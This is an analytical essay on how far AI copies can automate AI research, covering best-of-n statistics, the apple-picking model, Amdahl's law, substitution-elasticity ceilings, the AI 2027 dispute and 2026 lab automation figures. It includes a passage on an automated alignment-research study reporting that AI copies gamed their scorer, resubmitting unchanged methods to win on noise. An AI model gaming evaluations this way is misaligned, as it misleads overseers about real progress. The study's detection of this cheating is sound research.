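How much repeated attempts help depends on how much they vary in quality. If their quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), about one attempt in 740 lands at least three standard deviations above the average, so about 500 attempts give an even chance of at least one that good. A company with thousands of copies could make that many attempts in an afternoon if the task were short. But only about one attempt in a billion lands at least six standard deviations above the average, so doubling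 the gap takes over a million times as many attempts.

These numbers make it hard to treat one better researcher as equal to a fixed number of copies. In Tom Davidson's model, someone nearly six standard deviations above average counts as about 500 researchers. Finding an attempt that far above a model's average would take more than a hundred million tries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Davidson's standard deviations measure differences between people, while the others measure differences between attempts by one model. Still, they show that the number of copies needed depends heavily on what the copies are meant to do. Five hundred ordinary researchers might do as much useful work in total as one brilliant researcher, yet almost never have an idea as good as that researcher's best.

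Once the number of attempts is large, a small improvement in the model also helps as much as adding many copies. The best of ten million attempts is about 5.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a hundred million about 5.6. A new model whose average attempt is 0.4 standard deviations better therefore gains as much as the old model would from ten times as many attempts.

All this assumes that the quality of a model's ideas follows a normal distribution, and real data are most likely to depart from that distribution at the far end. If a model has ideas far better than its usual ones more often than a normal distribution predicts, far fewer copies would be enough. Experiments with a few hundred attempts can't show how good a one-in-a-million idea would be.

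### When the judge makes mistakes

A real judge makes random errors. If these errors have the same standard deviation as the true quality of the attempts, selecting the attempt with the highest score gives only about 71% of the improvement that a perfect judge would give. To gain three standard deviations of quality on average, the company then needs nearly 60,000 attempts instead of about 500. The winning attempt will also look twice as good as it is, because a very high score is usually due to luck as well as quality.

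The outcome is worse when good attempts are rare and the judge sometimes accepts bad ones. Say one attempt in a thousand contains a real discovery and the judge wrongly approves 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 attempts, it approves about 100 discoveries and about 1,000 mistakes. Ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many of each, so the share of real discoveries among the approved results would stay at about 9%. Someone still has to separate the discoveries from the mistakes, and if that takes an expert, the company will be short of people who can recognise discoveries instead of people who can make them.

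Whether many copies can replace a better researcher depends largely on how easily and reliably their answers can be checked. When a program can check each answer, as Lean does for formal proofs, a success rate of one in a thousand can be enough. If an expert has to spend a day reading each answer, even one in fifty is probably too low, because finding one good result would take weeks.

AI research lies somewhere between the two. A program can measure how fast a piece of code runs, and a short training run can test a small change to a model. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out takes a large training run. Even if the copies can easily produce many ideas for such methods, checking them uses scarce experiment compute, so research taste still matters.

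### Automated researchers against 28 people

The most direct comparison between repeated AI attempts and human researchers comes from alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and making things up, in small open models.

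For each kind, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature and the other copies' results, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed, averaged over three to five public tests. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. This made it harder to do well by exploiting a single test. They also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

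The 28 human participants had an average of two and a half years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten kinds of behaviour. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average the copies got ahead after 6.4 hours. Each AI copy cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the people earned $150 an hour. Five copies running for 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours, though the $960 excludes the cost of the chips used for training.

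This result is weaker evidence for many attempts than it looks, because the copies could fix whatever went wrong and try again. The people each submitted a written idea, which Chen and colleagues implemented, and never saw a score. The AI result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy evaluations, so it is biased upwards, as described above. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct and that the people, though experienced, may not have been among the strongest in the field.

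In the results on deception, the AI researchers' lead over humans depends on whether averages or best results are compared. Anthropic reports that the AI researchers closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. Yet the best AI method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which must have been several times as good as the average one. So a person with no feedback came fairly close to what the copies achieved in more than 150 attempts. This suggests that a good researcher's first idea can do nearly as well as a lot of trial and error, and that a company can also improve its results by selecting the best of several human ideas.

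Another part of the study is more favourable to the copies. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the copies chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that human judgement about where to start was not the scarce input. However, these were well-studied problems, and the copies could drop the human idea once they had given it a fair try. On the flattery problem, 98% of the methods the copies proposed built on one published technique, so earlier researchers had already worked out where to look.

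The copies also read one another's results, which may have helped them do better than they would have with independent attempts. When Chen and colleagues prevented this on one of the problems, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each version only once, so the difference may be chance. If it is real, the formula for repeated attempts understates what copies can do, because p rises as they learn from earlier failures.

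The copies don't always learn what the company wants, though. A monitoring program caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the copy resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard. None of the 39 became a method that the study reported, but they show how a large number of attempts can exploit weak scoring. A person with one idea has few chances to benefit from random scoring errors.

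Chen and colleagues checked whether the improvements were real by testing the leading methods on a benchmark the copies had never seen. The top method improved on the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The improvements also mostly held up in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The judge was therefore good enough for the copies to find methods that work. But the comparison with the human ideas used the tests the copies had been trying to score well on.

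Chen and colleagues also gave a weaker model work that a company would normally give to its own experts. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The version that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, had closed 72%. Sonnet 5 nearly matched the company's own process on this measure, but it was optimising for that measure, while Anthropic's training has to deal with many behaviours that the study didn't test.

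In most of the study, a check took half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect that more serious failures may show up only when a model works on its own for days. If each check took a week, 150 attempts by five copies would take 30 weeks, unless the company had the chips to run more checks at once.

### The apple-picking model

In the deception study the copies kept improving for many hours, but on most of the Erdős problems further attempts achieved nothing. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a simple explanation of why agents might make quick progress and then stop. Cunningham and Shetty work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. In their model, possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. A robot picks apples cheaply and faster than people do, but only people can reach the apples above a certain height.

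Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach. The share left on the tree is then:

h e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on AI agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so increasing x_A doesn't change the second.

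Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people for the same money (r_A = 1, r_H = 0.1). After one unit of spending, agents working alone leave 62% of the apples and people working alone leave 90%. After five units, agents leave 40% and people leave 61%. By then the agents have picked almost every apple they can reach, while people catch up after a little more than nine units and leave only 14% after twenty. The best plan is to spend the first 2.6 units on agents and the rest on people.

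In this model, agents' contributions don't add up the way people's do. Cunningham and Shetty estimated, from what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that an agent in March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. But running the agent twice would not give twice the improvement, because the first run would already have found the improvements within the agent's reach. Each new AI model therefore brings a one-time jump in progress, after which people continue at the same proportional rate as before.

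In METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks from 2024, extra attempts helped the AI agents of that time much less than extra time helped human experts. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, split across several attempts of which only the best counted, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

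That result is out of date as a measure of what agents can do. In TasteVal, the best models were still ahead of the experts after 40 hours. The tasks are different, so this doesn't show how today's models would do on RE-Bench, but in at least some kinds of research, people evidently no longer reliably pull ahead after eight hours. Individual agents have become more capable, which corresponds to taller robots in the model.

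Evidence on what agents choose to try is also mixed. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they made training around 11% faster. Most were adjustments to settings, although he had missed them when working by hand. In a public competition to train a similar model as quickly as possible, people contributed a new training algorithm called Muon that cut the time by 21%, whereas two improvements by AI systems saved about 1% each. People had an advantage in this comparison, because Muon came in 2024, when there were many more improvements left to find. In January 2026, a system called TTT-Discover beat the best human versions of one piece of chip software by more than 15%. Experts described its strategy as similar to that of the best humans but better executed.

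The model's central assumption is that an agent has no chance of reaching a high apple. This is hard to test because Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as whatever an agent can find, so anything an agent discovers counts as a low apple after the fact. Researchers can test whether progress stops as more attempts are made, and the evidence suggests that it slows down without a clear stopping point. Brown and colleagues saw gains continue over four orders of magnitude. Astra solved some problems in only one of three attempts, which means those problems were neither reliably within its reach nor beyond it.

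More accurately, the chance of success probably falls steeply with height. If it falls tenfold with every step up, a company needs ten times as many attempts to climb one more step. Few companies can suddenly multiply their spending by ten, so at any given moment this looks much like a fixed limit. But if the price of running a model of a given ability continued to fall thirteenfold a year, the same money would buy a little more than one extra step each year, even if the model's ability did not improve. Tadepalli makes the related criticism that the apple-picking model treats AI labour as abundant and so leaves out the effect of making it cheaper.

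The model also leaves out how one discovery can help with the next. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that an improvement by a person often gives agents new things to adjust, and the alignment study suggests that agents can build on one another's results. Both effects would let agents make more progress than the equation implies.

When AI agents improve the algorithm that produces them, each improvement makes the next generation more capable, so it can find improvements that earlier agents could not. Cunningham and Shetty show that progress can then sustain itself without people, but only if there are enough improvements just beyond the agents' current ability. If there are too few, each generation gains less ability than the one before.

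They suspect that some parts of AI research have more improvements that agents can find than others. Agents may do well at improving the prompts and software around a finished model, because changes there are quick to test. Pretraining probably offers them fewer improvements, because finding out whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. Very few people can lead pretraining work, by the Chinese headhunter's count.

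## How a task AI cannot do limits total research output

Suppose a company's AI agents could do an unlimited amount of nine-tenths of the work in AI research, and only people could do the rest. The agents might write all the code and run every experiment, while people still decided which problems to work on and which results to believe. Extra copies would produce more results for people to judge, and at some point the people would fall behind. Total research output would then depend on how well the company could manage with less human judgement per result.

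### Amdahl's law and the O-ring theory

Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to make programs run faster. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole program when only part of it becomes faster. If a share p of the running time becomes s times as fast, the program as a whole speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a program runs for 100 minutes and 90 of those minutes are made a thousand times as fast, that part takes about five seconds. The other ten minutes remain, so the whole program runs 9.9 times as fast. Even an infinite speed-up of the 90-minute part would make the program only ten times as fast. Amdahl's law, which describes this limit, assumes that the part that isn't sped up still has to run in full.

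The economist Michael Kremer made a similar argument about quality in 1993. His O-ring theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although thousands of other parts worked. In a simple example, a product needs ten steps and is worthless if any of them goes wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of the products work. If one step succeeds only half the time, about 46% work, and perfecting the other nine steps raises that only to 50%.

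Kremer also assumed that a firm can't replace one skilled worker with several less skilled workers on the same step. The growth equation assumes the opposite, so under it enough students can replace Alec Radford. Kremer's assumption fits better when nobody can tell which attempt at a step worked.

Both theories describe weakest-link dependence, in which tasks complement one another, so the task done worst or slowest limits total output. Neither theory shows how strong this dependence is in a particular kind of work, so economists use a more flexible formula for that.

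### The elasticity of substitution

Divide research into a large number of tasks, each of which would take people the same amount of labour, and let r be the output on each task. Total research output is then:

R = (average of r^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks can't substitute for each other, and total output equals the output of the least productive task. Doubling the eggs doesn't produce more cakes without more flour. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is also how Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a program's parts. At σ = 1, it becomes the geometric mean, and as σ grows large, it approaches the ordinary average, in which any task can fully replace any other.

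In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, illustrates the difference with two equally important tasks that both start at 1. If output on one of them rises to a million, the total stays at 1 when σ = 0, rises to 2 when σ = 0.5, and reaches 1,000 when σ = 1. With an ordinary average, it reaches about 500,000. If output on one task keeps rising without limit, the total is limited only when the elasticity, σ, is below 1.

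### Tadepalli's ceiling

Tadepalli applies this formula to AI research. A company has human researchers, L, and AI labour, X, which he measures by the number of researchers it would take to do the same work. People can do every task, but AI can do only the automated share, α, of the tasks. The company divides its people and its AI labour among the tasks so as to get as much research as possible. When AI labour is plentiful, people leave the automated tasks to AI, and research output is:

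R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The first term is the contribution of AI and the second is that of people.

If AI labour is scarce, automating more tasks soon stops helping. For example, the copies might be able to do only as much work as the company's own researchers, so that X equals L. Once AI can do half the tasks, the company's research labour has doubled, and all of it is useful. Raising the share of tasks AI can do to 90% would add nothing, because there is no more AI labour to put on the extra tasks.

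Now suppose AI labour is unlimited and AI can do 90% of the tasks. Two things raise output above what people alone could produce. First, all the researchers move to the remaining 10% of tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour as before. Second, the company has as much as it wants of everything else, which partly makes up for the human work that is still scarce. The size of this second effect depends on σ. At σ = 0 it is absent, and at σ = 0.61 it multiplies output by about 37. Together, the two effects give the ceiling on research output:

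L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

With 90% of tasks automated, research output can reach at most 10 times what people would produce alone if tasks can't substitute for each other at all, and about 366 times if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.61. The table shows this limit for other values of σ.

| σ | 50% automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
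| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |
| 0.83 | 59 | 760,000 | 580 billion |

The ceiling on research output depends as much on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, as on the share of tasks automated. With 90% of tasks automated and σ = 0, the ceiling is 10 times the output before automation. Automating nine-tenths of the remaining tasks would raise it to 100 times. The ceiling would also be 100 times if σ turned out to be 0.5 and the share automated stayed at 90%.

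No company would get near the largest numbers in the table, because output can never exceed the total of human and AI labour, and approaching the ceiling takes a lot of AI labour. With σ at 0.61 and 90% of tasks automated, AI labour equal to 100 times the human labour gives 68 times human-only output, 1,000 times gives about 207 times, and 10,000 times gives 315 times. At σ = 0, AI labour of only nine times the human labour reaches the ceiling of 10, and any more adds nothing.

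These multiples measure research effort, and progress speeds up by less. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, a 366-fold increase in effort makes progress about 19 times as fast.

Tadepalli takes the value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, not from evidence about AI research, and he considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. Other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. Over Tadepalli's range, the ceiling with 90% of tasks automated runs from 10 to about 760,000, so the limit on total output would be very uncertain even if we knew exactly which tasks AI could do.

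### When only a few people can do the remaining work

Tadepalli treats human researchers as interchangeable, so anyone whose work AI takes over can help with the work that remains. This assumption is optimistic if the remaining work requires scarce expertise, because an engineer who used to debug training code can't necessarily decide which architecture to pursue.

Suppose the experts make up a tenth of the staff and already spend all their time on the tasks AI can't do. Nobody else can do those tasks, so the company loses the tenfold gain from moving people onto them. At σ = 0.61 the ceiling falls from 366 to about 37 times human-only output, and at σ = 0 the company gains nothing from automating the other 90% of the work. If the experts had previously spent half their time on tasks that AI now does, they could do twice as much of the work AI can't do, and the ceilings would be about 73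 times human-only output at σ = 0.61 and 2 times at σ = 0. A shortage of experts can therefore limit output far more than their small share of the tasks suggests.

The ceiling also depends on AI contributing nothing at all to those tasks. In Tadepalli's example with interchangeable researchers, suppose AI labour could do the remaining tasks at a thousandth of a person's productivity. If AI labour were 1,000 times human labour, the company would put about a quarter of it on those tasks, but output would rise only from 207 to 217 times the human-only level. If AI labour were a million times human labour, output would pass 100,000 times the human-only level, far above the old ceiling of 366.

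So a company with a moderate amount of AI labour would get almost the same research output from an AI that is useless at a task as from one that is merely terrible at it. As AI labour grows, output hits a ceiling only if the AI is useless at the task. But the calculation assumes that many terrible attempts add up to one good one, which is doubtful if the task is judging results.

### What the model implies for research fields

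Benjamin Jones uses nearly the same formula to ask how much AI could speed up research in any field, from cancer drugs to software. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines so as to make the fastest progress. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. He mostly sets σ at 0.5 (in his notation, θ = −1) and assumes machines start with a third of the spending, since people account for about two-thirds of research budgets in data from the United States and other rich countries.

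Making AI much better at tasks that machines already do would speed up progress only a little. If machines became infinitely productive at all of these tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI did half of them and became infinitely good at that half, while microscopes and other equipment stayed the same, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

Taking over people's tasks has a much larger effect. If machines took over a quarter of people's current tasks and were infinitely good at everything they did, progress could be up to 4 times as fast. If they took over 90%, it could be up to 225 times as fast. These figures use the same arithmetic as Tadepalli's ceiling. People start with two-thirds of the spending, so automating 90% of their work leaves tasks that originally accounted for a fifteenth of the spending. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is therefore 15 squared, or 225.

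Jones also calculates that machines would have to take over about half of people's tasks before progress could become ten times as fast, however good the machines were. If they took over 60% of tasks, they would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80% about ten times. He therefore doubts that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase for millions of very capable AI copies, would transform a field in which most of the work can't be done on a computer.

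His evidence for a low σ includes a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The results implied an elasticity below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the typical one. This is direct evidence about research, but it concerns differences between people on a team, which may be a poor guide to what happens when AI takes over whole tasks.

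Jones also points out that huge improvements in research tools have not led to explosive progress. It would take him a lifetime to do by hand a matrix calculation that his computer finishes in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at nearly that rate. The example shows that other tasks matter, but it is less useful for estimating the elasticity σ, because the limited gain could reflect either a low σ or the task's small share of the work. Even at σ = 1, a billionfold improvement in a task that makes up 2% of the work would raise output by only about half.

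Jones thinks superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but that experiments would limit its effect in drug development or particle physics. AI research is probably closer to software than to particle physics, but it also needs chip time for experiments, and Jones's figures for other fields can't be used to estimate that need.

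### What it implies for the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones, whose work underlies the standard growth equation, and Christopher Tonetti (2026) expect slow gains for the economy as a whole. They set σ at 0.3, which makes bottlenecks stronger than in most of the other models.

They first estimated how much automation contributed to past growth in the United States. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks in several industries and judge how far each was automated at different dates, which they call "heroic measurement". They estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of later productivity growth in private business would not have happened. The exact figure is uncertain, because halving the automation rates that ChatGPT reported changes several of their results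 considerably. But the estimate illustrates their view that growth comes mainly from giving machines more tasks. Machines improve faster than people, so productivity at a task grows faster once machines take it over.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise total output by less than 1%. All the thinking work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of the economy, and making that infinitely productive would raise output by just under 20%, or by 50% if σ = 0.5.

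These gains are much smaller than Tadepalli's ceilings, partly because the exercise holds the rest of the economy fixed, so people whose work is automated don't move into other jobs. The same restriction would lower the ceiling tenfold in the example with 90% of research automated. This restriction is reasonable for the first months after a sudden change, and for workers who can't do the remaining jobs, but too pessimistic for an economy with years to adjust.

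In their main forecasts, automation spreads over time. AI produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. If this happens at the pace of past automation in private business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the forecast shows that strong bottlenecks can delay a growth explosion without preventing it.

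In the slow forecast, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether AI eventually does every task or leaves 3% of them to people forever. The outcome over that period depends on how fast the remaining human work shrinks. For AI research, this suggests that people who disagree about whether AI will ever do everything an expert does could still agree about the next few years, if they agree about how quickly AI is taking over tasks.

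Slow growth in the economy wouldn't imply slow progress in AI. Much of the economy is physical work and care, such as rewiring buildings or helping people with dementia, and AI research involves hardly any of either. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck": a discovery first has to get through all the steps of research, and then its effect on overall output depends on the industries that improve most slowly. An AI company trying to build better models faces only the first bottleneck. It can also install a new model on its chips much faster than an industry can replace its machines.

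### The dispute over AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, by contrast, predicts that AI would fit more than a century of research into a few years. Its forecast starts with how long people would need to reach each stage of AI progress without AI's help or more chips, then divides that time by how much AI speeds them up. People alone would need 3.4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, another 19 years to reach a researcher vastly better than any person, and 95 more to reach superintelligence at everything. The assumed speed-ups are 5-fold once there is a superhuman coder, and 25-fold, 250-fold and 2,000-fold at the next three stages.

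In April 2025 snewman, a LessWrong writer, argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that such speed-ups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. Besides running experiments, AI researchers collect and clean data, design tests for models, manage training runs and check that models are safe. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. The discussion under the post, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, includes a numerical example. Suppose AI is superhuman at 190 of 200 activities but no better than people at the other ten. If those ten make up even 1% of the work, research can't go more than 100 times as fast.

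Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a form of this objection. Suppose AI can't speed up the implementation of experiments, which takes half of researchers' time, but is extremely good at choosing which experiments to run. By Amdahl's law, research could go at most twice as fast. But if the chosen experiments are five times as informative, the company learns about five times as much. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this gain because it measures only how much faster the same work gets done.

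The answer is right that research taste multiplies the value of everything that follows, but it helps less with the present shortage, which is of taste itself. Snewman pointed out that AI would probably learn to choose experiments well only after it had learned to carry them out, which is roughly what has happened with Claude. An AI that programs well can't make up for a shortage of good ideas the way an AI with good taste could make up for a shortage of programmers.

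In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, snewman withdrew part of his argument, the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after the "superhuman AI researcher" stage. He had taken the term to mean an AI that does what people with that job title do. Ryan Greenblatt explained in reply that each stage in the forecast refers to AI's weakest relevant ability, so a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best people at every human task that could otherwise hold research up.

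If the superhuman AI researcher must by definition be good at everything, it will take longer to build, and the company has to build it without help from such an AI. Greenblatt thought that it would probably need to match or beat the best human experts at nearly everything except vision. Snewman therefore considered raising his estimate of how long the early stages would take. In the forecast, the bottleneck now delays the start of the fastest progress instead of slowing that progress.

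How long this limit would last depends on how unevenly AI's abilities develop. Lifland expected them to develop fairly evenly. He argued that a programming project that takes people months has few intermediate results that a computer can check, so training AI to do it should be nearly as hard as training it for vaguer kinds of work. AI would then master long programming projects and research judgement at about the same time. The wide gap between models' scores on TasteVal and on choosing research proposals is some evidence against this, although TasteVal's tasks are far shorter than the projects Lifland had in mind.

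### Choosing work that AI can do

A company can change which research it does after AI speeds up part of it. Suppose it divides its researchers equally between two lines of work that both make training more efficient, and AI makes the first 30 times as productive but doesn't help with the second. Either kind of improvement is useful without the other, so the company can move everyone to the first line and do up to 30 times as much research. If every project needed both kinds of work, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to about two.

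The company won't gain the full factor of 30, because good ideas in the first line of work will run short. If the duplication exponent is 0.5 within each line, the best division of researchers makes progress about four times as fast, which is still twice the limit from Amdahl's law. The gain could be larger if AI could speed up many lines, or smaller if the most valuable discoveries were all in the other line.

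A company can often replace one project with another, but the steps within a project usually complement one another. A company short of people who can lead large pretraining runs can put more effort into improving finished models, where AI agents can test changes quickly. It can't avoid a step that every project needs by switching projects. If someone has to decide which lines of work should get the chips, moving researchers between those lines doesn't reduce the need for that decision.

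A related criticism is that these models start from a fixed list of tasks. A list made by watching people includes work that people do only because of their own limitations. For example, human researchers think hard about which of twenty small code changes to try because testing all twenty would take too long. AI agents could test them all, so no one would need to choose among them, even if AI never learned to choose well. A model that included choosing the change as a task AI can't do would predict a bottleneck that no longer existed.

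Jones and Tonetti defend a fixed list of tasks by defining each task broadly. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. In their model, a new method raises productivity at an old task, so the list can stay the same. Adding entirely new tasks to a model with strong complements could also, oddly, reduce output, because each would be another possible weak link.

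This defends the theory well but does little to support any particular measurement, because the result depends on how broadly tasks are defined. A list of broad tasks might include "find a change that improves the code", which AI would do well by testing everything, while a more detailed list would count choosing what to test as a separate task, which the same AI would fail. Anyone who estimates the automated share from a detailed list of what researchers do today may therefore exaggerate the bottleneck. Testing everything also works only where each test takes little compute. Nobody can try twenty different designs for a frontier model at full scale, so the largest decisions still require choosing.

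A fixed list of research tasks can also make the path to full automation look shorter than it is, because it leaves out new work that new tools can create for people. Snewman expects AI research to need new kinds of expertise as models become more complex and move into new fields. The economist Bronwyn Hall, discussing Benjamin Jones's work, notes that computers took over enormous amounts of calculation in particle physics, but people's share of the important research tasks stayed high.

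### Before and after full automation

Until AI can do every research task, the main objections to Amdahl's law show only that the bottleneck is weaker, not that it is gone. Moving researchers to other projects helps when those projects are worthwhile, and brute-force testing helps when tests need few resources. Neither helps much with the resource-intensive decisions that every project depends on, where the best experts seem most valuable. Defining AI as able to do every task doesn't remove the bottleneck at this stage, because that AI doesn't exist yet.

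Once AI can do every task at least as well as the best researchers, the definition becomes relevant. Tadepalli's ceiling no longer applies, because the model behind it always leaves some tasks to people. Even at a task where AI is only as good as a person, a copy that works thirty times as fast finishes in a thirtieth of the time. Chip time and steps that must be done in order can still limit progress.

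A commenter on snewman's second post defended large speed-ups by imagining an AI company with only 300 employees, all of ordinary ability and all thinking 100 times more slowly. Such a company would surely fall far behind OpenAI even with the same chips, so the opposite change should put a company far ahead. Snewman replied that building models may involve more than thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data. The comparison also works much better after full automation than before, because the opposite of a company that is slow at everything is one that is fast at everything. Today's companies are speeding up some tasks far more than others.

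The change from one situation to the other could be abrupt. At σ = 0.61, automating the first half of the work raises the ceiling to only about six times human-only output. Going from 90% to 99% automated raises it from 366 times to 134,000 times, and automating the last 1% removes it. If AI labour is already abundant by then, most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, and a company could see fairly modest gains for years before that.

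## Which research steps still need people in 2026

The share of AI research that counts as automated depends on how much human help the definition allows. Anthropic measured the automated share of its own research for August 2026 at 26% by one standard and zero by a stricter one.

### What "leads" means

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a six-level scale from Epoch AI that Anthropic uses to rate its work. At the bottom level, AL0, AI has no part in a task. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large portions of the task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no person involved.

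Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was at AL5. So people were still directing Claude closely for about two-thirds of the work.

The word "leads" overstates Claude's role. Claude could count as leading when a researcher asks it to find out why a training run is unstable, even though the researcher chose the question and judged the answer. Tadepalli's automated share includes only tasks that AI can do without people. Even if the whole 26% qualified and Anthropic had unlimited copies of Claude, his formula with σ at 0.61 would cap research output at about 2.2 times what people would produce alone. But the formula leaves out Claude's help with the other 74%, which may be most of the present benefit.

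The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is also hard to interpret. Many tasks may have been just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads" in February, in which case a modest improvement would have moved them all across it at once. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

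### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would set its own research questions and need less supervision, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI therefore aims to automate the choice of research questions about eighteen months after automating well-defined tasks.

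OpenAI's coding agents still often need human help on longer tasks. The company had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. This figure counts a one-line hint the same as a complete change of plan, so it doesn't show how much of the work the person did. Still, many of these agents would presumably have failed without help, and a company that runs thousands of copies can't give each of them an attentive supervisor.

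By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, using Epoch AI's taxonomy, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small share of their output. This is only weak evidence that they can't plan, because a decision that redirects a month of research can fit in one sentence, while the code for it may take thousands of lines. However, OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

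### Work that no longer waits for people

At the start of 2025, people at AI companies still wrote nearly all the code. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

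Claude improved at open-ended debugging more recently. On the least clearly specified coding tasks, it succeeded without correction about 26% of the time in late 2025 and 76% of the time in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged success, and engineers may have given Claude different tasks as they came to trust it more. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

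OpenAI has some indirect evidence that doesn't depend on an AI judge. Several of its teams held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. The most likely explanation is that researchers were getting help from agents instead.

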